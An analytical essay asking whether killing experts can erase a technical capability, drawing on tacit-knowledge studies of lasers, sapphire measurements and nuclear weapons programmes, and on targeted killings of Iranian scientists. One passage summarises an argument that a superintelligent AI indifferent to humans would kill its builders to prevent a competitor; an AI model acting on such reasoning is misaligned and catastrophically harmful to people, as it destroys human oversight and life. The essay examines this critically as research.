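# Whether killing experts can erase a technical capability: tacit knowledge and relearning

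## The question, and where a technical capability is kept

Some technical abilities depend on skills that nobody has written down. This can suggest that such an ability would disappear if the people who have it died, and governments have killed weapons scientists partly for that reason. Whether the ability would disappear is an empirical question, and the evidence is scattered across the sociology of science, the history of industry and the record of weapons programmes.

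Anyone with a written recipe, an oven and a little practice can bake a cake after the cook who devised it has died. But if only one weaver knows how to set up a loom for a certain cloth, and she dies without training an apprentice, the loom and the cloth remain but nobody can make more until someone relearns the setup through long trial and error. Most advanced technology lies somewhere between these cases, depending partly on written instructions and partly on practitioners' skill.

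A technical capability is a group's ability to produce a working result reliably, which is more than knowing in principle how the thing works. A physics graduate can explain how a gas centrifuge separates uranium, but a group has the capability only when its centrifuges run day after day without breaking.

A technical capability draws on both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is set out in words, symbols, drawings or code, so others can store and copy it without its author. Tacit knowledge has not been fully written down, and perhaps cannot be, and people pass it on mainly through practice and personal contact. Both definitions follow the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007). The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted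 in Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, 2013).

Carrigan describes a case in which the instructions left out something that could have been written in one sentence. Iranian engineers had the materials for centrifuges and plenty of information about building them, yet many of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat and skin they left were enough to unbalance a rotor. The engineers discovered this by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work. Other skills are difficult to write down even when the people who have them try hard to explain them, as the sociologist Harry Collins found in his studies of laboratories.

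### The places that hold know-how

Researchers who study organisations have drawn up several inventories of where know-how resides. Barley, Treem and Kuhn (2018) list individuals, bodies, routines, technologies and practices. Argote and Fahrenkopf (2016), in *Knowledge transfer in organizations*, work with members, tasks, tools and networks. Interviews at mostly very large companies, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* reports, located an organisation's memory in employees' minds and working relationships, in databases and file cabinets, and in the processes by which people do their jobs. None of these inventories stops at the heads of the experts. For the question of what survives their deaths, seven places matter:

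- experts, who can produce the result today;
- junior staff and students, who have part of the skill and could grow into the rest;
- documents and code;
- machines, which may do automatically what somebody once did by hand;
- finished products, which an engineer can measure, take apart and copy;
- organisations, whose routines, suppliers and division of labour outlast any one employee;
- other countries, where people have the same skill or a neighbouring one, and can teach it.

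These seven hold different things, and some are of no use without others. A drawing is useless without someone who can read it, and much of what experts know is how to use the documents and machines around them. Ernest Lawrence's students at Berkeley, for example, knew things about building the early cyclotron, the first successful circular particle accelerator, that his group's many published papers did not convey. Dennis reports that builders elsewhere still often failed unless they had access to one of these students. When the physicist Merle Tuve decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

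Where know-how is kept also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so a laboratory today needs only training on the machine it has bought. Losing one technician could have stopped the work in the early years but would now be an inconvenience. People still need to know how to build the machine, but they work for a manufacturer, not at the bench.

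Carrigan finds that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for the important work. They educated their own scientists and, in the early years, sent some of them to foreign laboratories for training. In South Africa, five laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. On this record, help from abroad has mostly meant training for a country's own people. A programme that lost its senior staff could try this again if it had suitable graduates to send and someone willing to take them.

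### Erasure, delay and degradation

The loss of experts can erase, delay or degrade a technical capability. An erased capability disappears until somebody reinvents it, repeating much of the original research. A delayed capability returns later, because the survivors relearn it with the help of the people, records, machines or products that remain. A degraded capability continues at lower quality, with more failures or a cruder design.

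Real forecasts tend to blend claims about delay, degradation and erasure. After Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, the former US diplomat Mark Fitzpatrick said that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would finish the job eventually (Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, 2025). He was predicting both delay and degradation, and ruling out erasure. In the same report, Israel's ambassador to France said that the killings made it "almost" impossible for Iran to build a weapon, and also that they had set the programme back by quite a number of years. The claim of a setback needs much less evidence than the claim of near impossibility, and accepting it is not in itself a reason to accept the stronger claim.

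A delay matters only against a deadline. Suppose that a group would have finished its work at time C, that the loss of its experts costs it a further period d, and that the deadline falls at D. The loss changes the outcome only if

C < D < C + d

so that the group would have met the deadline before and will miss it now. A firm that would have had its product ready in March, and loses six months, misses a trade fair in June. It still makes the one in December, and it was going to miss the one in February anyway.

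Weapons programmes seldom face such a clear deadline. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a "show stopper". On this account, the delay is useful because it gives diplomacy and economic measures time to work, so its value depends on how that time is used.

Delays also vary widely in length. The missing gloves delayed Iran's engineers by weeks. Dennis reports that the US weapons laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about fifty people at that level. A programme that lost its equivalent of those fifty would face a far more serious problem. But a government content with something cruder might not wait ten years for a first-rate designer, and would then be accepting degradation to shorten the delay.

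### The erasure argument

The claim that killing the experts would remove a capability rests on five premises:

1. The capability depends on knowledge that exists only in people.
2. Those people are so few that an attacker could remove nearly all of them.
3. The survivors cannot rebuild the knowledge from documents, machines and products in the time that matters.
4. They cannot replace it from students, adjacent fields or abroad.
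5. The attack does not make them try harder.

The conclusion depends on every one of these. In a hypothetical town with a single bell foundry, one master judges by eye when the molten bronze is ready to pour. The town has promised a cathedral a new bell within two years. A rival town that wants the commission has the master killed.

If the master kept a casting book with temperatures and timings that a careful newcomer can follow with a thermometer, the knowledge was never only in the master's head. If two retired founders live down the road and can still pour a bell, the master was not the only one who knew how. Or suppose there is no book and nobody else has the skill, but the workers still have the furnace, the moulds and a tower full of old bells to measure. They ruin eight castings, but after fourteen months the ninth gives the cathedral a bell that rings true. Or the workers learn nothing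 from the moulds, and the town hires a maker of bronze cannon from the next valley, who learns in a season how casting bells differs from casting cannon. Finally, the council may have been about to let the foundry close for lack of money. Angry at the murder, it funds a second furnace and four apprentices, and work that would have taken three years takes eighteen months.

In each version one premise fails, and the town keeps its commission even if the other premises hold. The murder may still leave the town without a new bell for a year or more, and its next few bells may sound worse, but the rival has not destroyed the town's ability to make them.

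All five premises have to hold, so moderate confidence in each gives rather little confidence in the whole argument. If each premise has an 80 per cent probability given those before it, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The premise about effort differs from the others because effort affects the outcome through them. Surviving records and students help only as far as a government will spend money on using them, and an attack that leads it to spend more shortens the time the survivors need to rebuild the capability.

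### Who has relied on it

States that attacked weapons scientists have relied on some version of this argument for decades. The political scientists Jordan and Whitlark, in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, count nearly 100 instances of "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025. The term covers capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries have targeted scientists working on nine national programmes. Some of these attacks did not depend on the full argument. A state that captures a scientist may want the knowledge for itself, and one that threatens a scientist may mainly hope to frighten others away.

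The fullest statement of the case is the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, which argues that the attacks of June 2025 did serious harm to Iran's programme. Because the programme was secret, it says, full knowledge of the latest work and of how its parts fitted together probably existed "only in the heads of a few". It adds that Israel destroyed a copy of the programme's archive, wrecked facilities that probably held equipment and data, and threatened a far larger group of scientists with death if they took up the work. The loss of the archive and equipment affects what survivors could rebuild, and the threats affect who would replace the dead, both of which the killings alone would leave open. The Institute concludes only that building a weapon will be notably harder, which falls well short of erasure. The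 destroyed copy of the archive was kept in a basement, and the programme may well have had another elsewhere.

Critics mostly dispute the premises about successors and effort. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, argues that killing experts may slow the work but cannot erase what they have already taught others, and points out that Iran's parliament voted to expand uranium enrichment after a leading scientist was killed in 2020. That law also depended on whether Iran got relief from sanctions, so the killing was at most one cause among several. Kondrateva (2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation told the Russian broadcaster Vesti that the dead professors' students were now working as engineers for the country. An official in that post would say so whether or not it was true. Former senior intelligence and security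 officials, in Ynetnews' *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear* (2026), also judged that Iran still had the expertise to rebuild, which is stronger evidence.

Whether such killing would work is a separate question from whether it could be right or lawful.

The argument appears in an extreme form in discussions of AI. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, reasons that people who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, so an AI indifferent to them would have a reason to remove them. Soares adds in a footnote that he expects this to be easier than monitoring everyone for attempts to build a competitor. If nobody is left alive, the premises about survivors, replacements and effort hold trivially, since papers and machines are useless without people to use them. The premises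 are much harder to defend if only the leading researchers at some AI developers are killed. Other engineers would still be alive, and the model weights, the numbers set by training that are enough to run an AI model with suitable hardware and code, would still be on disk.

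## Tacit knowledge: what written instructions leave out

The first premise of the erasure argument is that a capability depends on knowledge that exists only in people. This premise usually rests on Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with the examples of cycling and swimming. A cyclist keeps her balance by coordinating many small movements, but she may not know how she does it, or may be wrong about how. If she concentrated fully on each movement, she would lose the coordination and fall off.

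Polanyi found the same pattern in skills of judgement. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but need bedside practice to recognise the disease in a patient. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

Teachers pass on such skills, but Polanyi thought they never pass them on completely. A teacher can name some of the movements, and a study of the body in motion can identify more, but the pupil still has to find the knack of combining them. An apprentice can also pick up rules "not explicitly known to the master himself", as Polanyi put it in a passage that Front Porch Republic quotes. A master who tried to write everything down would leave those rules out.

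Polanyi extended the idea to modern industry. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, quotes his remark that even making cloth or steel involves some "unspecifiable know-how" essential to the efficiency of the work and the quality of the product. This point is more about degradation than erasure, since a steelworks that lost this know-how might still make steel, but worse steel at a higher cost.

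### The TEA laser

Polanyi argued mainly from familiar examples, while Harry Collins studied what happened when laboratories tried to copy each other's apparatus. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traces the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built one of the simpler models could build another in a few days.

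In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The British laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls or a scientist who moved from one laboratory to another. Their contact also had to be someone who had built the laser. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built one.

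In a *Physics Today* interview (*Q&A*, 2021), Collins described one detail that the written sources failed to convey. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, connected to its top electrode. A circuit diagram doesn't specify the length of the connecting lead, so a builder following it correctly would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The lead was then too long, and its inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. Scientists who had visited a working laser knew to build an awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

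The instructions for the electrodes overstated the precision required. The source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both versions worked. Collins estimated that the first British laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the second.

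The scientists with working lasers could not always have written better instructions, because they did not fully understand the device. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

This evidence comes from one device and a few laboratories. Collins acknowledged that the field probably suited his argument unusually well, because it was experimental and too new for scientists to have learned the necessary skills during their training. An established technique should depend less on visits.

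The builders were also outsiders, trying to learn a skill from another laboratory, often in another country. After an attack on a weapons programme or a firm, the people trying to recover the skill would usually include assistants who had worked beside the dead and seen how they set up their equipment. The laser study is therefore a good guide to what a distant rival cannot learn from papers, but survivors would probably lack less than the builders did.

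### The sapphire measurements

Collins later studied a much longer delay. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes measurements that a team at Moscow State University made about 20 years earlier, and that nobody in the West repeated until 1999. The team had measured how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating after someone sets it ringing. Physicists express this as a quality factor, Q. For a crystal that vibrates f times a second, the vibration falls to half its size in about

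0.22 × Q / f seconds.

The Moscow team reported values of Q up to 400 million. The samples vibrated roughly 40,000 times a second, so a crystal with the highest reported Q would take about 37 minutes to lose half its vibration. Sapphire of that quality would make good mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, so several Western universities tried to repeat the measurement. None got above about 50 million, at which a crystal would lose half its vibration in less than five minutes.

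The hard part was suspending the crystal. It sits in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and energy can leak into the thread, its clamp or the remaining air. In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks without success. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was worse than he had said.

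He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. After a week's more work, the group measured a Q above 100 million and got a similar result with a crystal grown in America. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so by then the technique would have survived the loss of everyone in Moscow who knew it.

Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to tacit knowledge. The Cold War had kept the groups apart, some Western physicists distrusted the result, and others could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals developed for the military. Such doubts affect how long people will keep trying. The Glasgow physicists said the main thing they learned from Checkhov was patience. They would have accepted a reading after a morning's work, but he would spend days changing the set-up by tiny amounts. Another physicist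 told Collins that a helium–neon laser takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe in it without knowing that it could work. Survivors of an attack would at least know that their own group had succeeded before.

Collins suggests that scientists should publish how hard an experiment was. In an imaginary example, the first success takes 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, while a practised group now needs about seven two-hour runs for a new sample. The difference between 165 days and 14 hours gives some idea of how much time a skill can save. Someone trying to recover the skill would be less likely to give up after 40 runs if they knew that the first success had taken about 165.

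### What people learn from a visit

From the sapphire case Collins drew up a list of five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on by personal contact:

1. Concealed knowledge is what scientists keep to themselves, or what a journal has no space to print. Checkhov pumped out the vacuum chamber for half as long as the Glasgow group did, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement. A published report would be unlikely to describe the trial runs.
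2. Mismatched salience means that expert and learner pay attention to different things, so the expert does not mention something and the learner does not ask. Checkhov hung his crystals on very short threads. A diagram in the Moscow group's book showed this, but a reader could easily take it for a simplified sketch.
3. Ostensive knowledge needs someone to point or demonstrate. The thread had to carry a little grease, such as pork fat. With too much the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. The experimenters judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal.
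4. Unrecognized knowledge is a habit that matters although the expert does not realise it, and that a visitor copies without realising it either. In the earlier study, Collins heard of a laser whose success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant.
5. Uncognized knowledge covers things that people do without knowing how, such as forming correct sentences in their native language. The sapphire case offers no example, because the two groups already shared the same broad language of science.

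The first four can shrink as people work on them. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found that only some people's skin gave the right kind of grease. Their notebook recorded when they had "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease". The skill depended on one man's body, but the group was already recording it in writing, and they could have gone back to using lard if Fred had been unavailable.

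### How a difficult procedure becomes routine

Collins describes four ways this happens. Through contact, newcomers notice things that were not obvious before, as when the Glasgow physicists saw how short the threads were. Scientists also come to understand their own methods better. Once they know that inductance matters, they can specify it in a paper, so readers no longer need a visit. Contact also spreads skills that nobody can yet explain, so more people have them even though the manuals are no better. Finally, someone can build the procedure into a machine that users only have to switch on.

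These routes weaken different premises of the erasure argument. A skill that spreads by contact may still exist only in people, but there are more of them to remove. Written rules and machines weaken the premise that the skill exists only in people, as when manufacturers built the skill of copying DNA into a machine. That premise is most plausible for a technique that is new, confined to one or two laboratories and poorly understood by its users.

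That period can be short. Eighteen months after news of the TEA laser came out, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. By the time Collins published his study, two or three firms were selling versions of the laser, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own.

### What would die with the holders

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorted tacit knowledge by why it stays unspoken. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's 2013 review of the book, describes the three types: relational, somatic and collective. They differ considerably in how much knowledge would be lost if the holders died.

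Relational knowledge is knowledge that someone could have put into words with a little more effort. The length of the laser's lead is an example, since one sentence would have covered it. If the people who know it die before anyone writes that sentence, the survivors have to find the fault by trial and error, but they can then write it down. A government that expects an attack can also have its experts record their methods in advance. The record would have gaps, because experts do not know which of their habits a stranger would need explained. An assistant working from the record while the expert was still alive would find many of these gaps.

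The ability to walk or ride a bicycle is somatic knowledge, which depends on a person's body and brain. Each person's somatic knowledge is lost when they die, however they die, and each new learner has to acquire it again. A teacher shortens the process. Without one, learners need working equipment, spare material that they can spoil and a way to tell when they have succeeded.

That last condition varies a great deal. Physics Today quotes Collins's remark that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. He could not tell whether anyone had a working early gravitational-wave detector, because physicists disagreed about whether such a detector should be detecting anything. Practising alone is much harder when people can't tell whether they have succeeded. Most people trying to rebuild a machine can see whether it runs, although the designers of a nuclear weapon may be unable to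 test it.

Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals draw on it by taking part in that community. It includes knowing what words and actions mean in a particular setting. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans argue that scientists also need it to judge each other's skill and trustworthiness. A language is similarly shared, and English would survive the death of its best writers because millions of other people would go on speaking it. A scientific community can likewise lose its leaders and keep its collective knowledge if enough colleagues and students go on working together. Collins thinks this is the type of knowledge that must remain tacit, but it is also the least likely to be lost when a few people are killed, unless the speciality is so small that the victims make up most of it.

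Taber doubts that collective knowledge has to stay tacit. If people can pick up the cues for how to act in a given setting, someone could in principle write those cues down and program them into a machine, and AI models have made that possibility less remote. If Taber is right, some of a community's collective knowledge might survive even if the whole community were destroyed.

### Secrecy, or skill?

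A simpler explanation for many failures to copy an experiment is that its inventors did not want anyone to copy it. Collins's own evidence supports this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article was always enough to show that you had done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who received visitors often answered questions without volunteering anything. One said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Some of what they held back would have been in notebooks and drawings. An outsider's failure to build a laser from journal articles is therefore weak evidence that colleagues with the laboratory's records would also have failed.

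Instructions written to be as complete as possible would be a fairer test. Collins mentions one such article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, then decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins wrote, he did not yet know whether the laboratory's laser would work.

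Psychology now offers better evidence, because many of its researchers work hard to help others repeat their studies. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 attempts to repeat well-known studies in psychology and related fields. They interviewed the lead researchers and about 20 others, and observed six of the projects. The replicating researchers tended to assume at first that they could simply follow the original procedure, but many then had to ask the original authors for details. One praised the original paper as thorough, but said the team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to the paper's authors.

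The replicators wrote very detailed protocols, but some of these were also unclear. A laboratory manager who worked on several joint replications described going through one protocol with its authors on a video call. Full disclosure seems to reduce what written instructions leave out, but not eliminate it. Much of what was missing, however, was relational knowledge that the authors could supply by answering questions. If the authors had been dead, the replicators would have had to guess it.

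Someone who wires a laser wrongly can see that there is no beam. In psychology a wrong guess can be harder to detect, because a failed replication may instead mean that the original effect was never real.

Brenninkmeijer and colleagues also saw skills that research assistants had to pick up through practice rather than by asking questions. One assistant had to learn to behave in a "strict and cold" way so that participants would feel stressed. She copied her supervisor, practised, and found her own way of doing it after a few participants. Another had to get a feel for operating an eye tracker, and her trainer suggested practising on a roommate. Neither skill seems likely to take years to recover.

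### The danger of an empty label

If every failed copy counts as evidence of missing tacit knowledge, the idea explains nothing. Collins's definition is open to this objection because it covers knowledge that people have not made explicit as well as knowledge that they cannot. Taber calls the relational type an "interloper" for a similar reason. If one person knows something and does not tell another, the first person's knowledge is explicit and the second person simply lacks it.

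Antonio Stradivari's violins show how easily people can credit the dead with a lost art. Players, makers and scientists have argued for more than a hundred years about whether any lost secret sets his violins apart from the best modern instruments, according to Gough's *Science and the Stradivarius*. Because that question is unsettled, it is hard to say what knowledge, if any, died with him.

A stricter test would compare people who have only the documents with people who have also visited a successful laboratory. The laser study comes close to this, and the visitors did better. But visitors may learn secrets as well as skills, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two.

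A surviving team that does not know why its machine fails will lose time whether the missing knowledge was tacit or merely unrecorded. But tacit knowledge may still be recoverable. In the laser and sapphire studies, people could find most of the missing details by experiment, learn them by practice or eventually describe them.

### Getting there without the original experts

Collins accepts that a laboratory might build a TEA laser from published sources, or even reinvent it without reading them. He notes that a British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced model, although the simpler design seems not to have occurred to them. If the Canadian team had disappeared before announcing its work, other laboratories might have produced a laser of this kind within months.

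Researchers also had more than one way to make the sapphire measurement. In July 1999, soon after the Glasgow group's success, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result using tungsten wire. Collins reports that an American group had meanwhile measured high values of Q in glass by an entirely different method.

A group that has lost its experts may also be free to build a working device by a different method. Some of the experts' knowledge may have existed nowhere else and be lost for good, but the capability depends on that knowledge only if no other method would work.

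## Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that if the world stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, it would in an important though qualified sense have uninvented them. Making them again would then partly require reinventing them. They were disagreeing with a claim often made by people who think nuclear disarmament is impossible, that nobody can uninvent the bomb. One group of prominent American defence scholars had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire.

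Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, because libraries everywhere hold copies. But skills decay without practice, and they can die out if no younger people learn them by working with experienced colleagues. In the text reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the two suggest that a halt of about two generations might be long enough for these skills to be lost. Engineers could then study the old diagrams, and even the old bombs, but these would not contain everything the makers had known.

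Uninvention need not be permanent. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill of making Palaeolithic flint tools, which industrial societies lost long ago, although no original toolmaker survives to confirm that the method is the same. MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that recovering a lost skill is not necessarily easier than acquiring it the first time. If that is true of nuclear weapons, they are the best possible example for the argument that a technical capability can be erased. The evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers, and later programmes that tried to repeat the laboratory's work.

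### A laboratory for 43 people

In 1942 the physicists planning Los Alamos expected a small job. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the rest would be easy once somebody had produced the fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium). Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

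The physicists understood the physics but had underestimated the engineering. By April 1943 they could teach the idea of the bomb to new recruits in five lectures. But they had assumed, for example, that they could buy one major component from the military, and they ended up designing and testing most of it themselves. The laboratory also hired an entomologist to help handle tiny samples of a new material.

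This shows that knowing the physics was not enough to build a bomb, but it does not show that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that it might have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering, though they think the historical record suggests otherwise. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of elsewhere. The first people to build anything also spend much of their time finding out which approaches fail. Successors with the laboratory's records could skip many of those failures, so the size of the original effort is a poor guide to how much work it would take to repeat.

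### What the designers said

Between 1989 and 1991 MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and its sister laboratory in California, Livermore. The interviews covered only unclassified matters. The designers had more than forty years of test results and computer programs of up to a million lines by then, so if written knowledge could replace a designer's judgement, it should already have done so.

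Weapons designers said that computer programs had not replaced their judgement. One said the programs explained at best 95 per cent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50 per cent. Another source called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 per cent of the expected size. Designers relied on their feel for which parts of a program to trust and how much an ageing component or a small change in manufacture would matter. One tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but could not, because it was "too dynamic".

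Factories also depended on the designers' judgement. When a component was nicked or scratched, production staff asked the laboratories whether it mattered, and a designer decided. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

Like Dennis, the interviewees thought full training took about ten years. They said a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy at the two laboratories. Either figure is small enough to make the erasure argument's second premise, that there are few experts, look plausible.

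Many of these people had a motive to stress their own importance. A ban on nuclear testing was under discussion, and the claim that sound judgement required experience of testing was an argument against it. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognise this problem, but point out that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to argue that their programs were good enough.

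A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons. Military demand for small, light warheads had pushed their designs close to the point where a minor error would cause failure. Simpler, heavier weapons tolerate larger errors. A country that lost its best designers might therefore be unable to produce new advanced weapons with any confidence for ten years or more, since training a designer takes ten years even when teachers are available. The interviews give much less reason to think that it would be unable to produce a simple weapon.

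### Copying a bomb from its plans

Later nuclear programmes come closer to testing what documents can do on their own. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. The Soviet team had been working on its own design but decided that a copy would be safer. No Soviet scientist had worked at Los Alamos, and nobody from Los Alamos joined the Soviet programme.

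The Soviet copy of the American bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original. When Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. By his account, Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The scientists were also inexperienced in production, so in 1948 the programme brought in a senior mechanical engineer to run it.

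Britain had better access to the people who had done the work. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, in several of the laboratory's divisions. They had to leave their written records behind. After the war they helped compile a working manual from memory and hoped it would spare Britain most of the labour, but it did not. They could list the bomb's components and explain the principle, but often did not know how to make the parts. The team set out in 1947 to copy the American bomb, changed the design twice, and tested it in 1952. Planners in 1944 had imagined a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's atomic work. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

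The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi give for the first six countries to test are approximate:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Contact with earlier designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | none existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | none, but had detailed documents |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no significant contact |
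| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | no significant contact |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | uncertain |

Every later programme took longer than the first, as one would expect if each had to create the skills afresh. But other things also affected speed, so the figures do not measure how much tacit knowledge was missing. Britain had more contact with experienced people than the Soviet Union did, yet took longer. Stalin gave his programme top priority, while British ministries were reluctant to release skilled staff and the country had less to spend on fissile material. All six countries also had to produce that material, which usually took far more money and labour than the design work. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody can infer from this record how many months or years it takes to design a weapon.

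More recent cases fit the same pattern but don't settle the matter. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. Iraq began its programme in the mid-1970s and bought much specialised equipment abroad, but had not built a weapon by 1991. A shortage of skilled people held it back, but so did a 1981 Israeli air raid that destroyed its intended source of plutonium.

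Livermore could draw on the American supply of fissile material, so a shortage doesn't explain its early failures. The laboratory opened in 1952, and staff with security clearances could read whatever Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first didn't even destroy the tower that held the bomb. A third test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected yield, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955.

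Livermore's early failures are weaker evidence than they first seem. The new laboratory had the documents and the material, but it deliberately chose not to copy Los Alamos. It used a different material in its first two bombs, hoping to make weapons smaller. The failures show that another group's documents may not help much with a new design, but not whether Livermore could have repeated an old one.

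### The first tests worked

As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every other country's first nuclear test succeeded. If building a bomb depended on skills that only direct contact could pass on, some of these countries should have failed at the first attempt. They accept that this counts against a strong version of their view, but reply that the newcomers had reinvented the skills before they tested.

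That reply is reasonable, but it implies that uninvention would in practice be a delay. The Soviet Union, France and China each built a working weapon without significant help from anyone who had designed one before. It took them between four and nine years, including the time needed to build new industries. A programme that had lost its designers but kept its factories would have less to rebuild. The Soviet case suggests that even very good documents may leave years of work, but it also shows that a determined government with capable scientists can do that work.

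Countries had less trouble moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb than building an atomic bomb in the first place. Three of the four countries known to have made this step after the United States did so faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter most for a country's first weapon.

### A design on paper

In the 1960s Livermore tested directly how far someone could get without any contact with weapons designers. Officials in Washington worried that an unknown "Nth country" might be the next to build a bomb. In spring 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of nuclear weapons work to design a bomb from open publications. A third joined in 1965, and the project ended in April 1967 after about three person-years of work.

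The organisers took tacit knowledge seriously, although they did not use the term. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. When the physicists wanted to know the result of an experiment, they described it on paper. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) explains that experienced bomb designers, whom they never met, calculated the outcome and sent it back.

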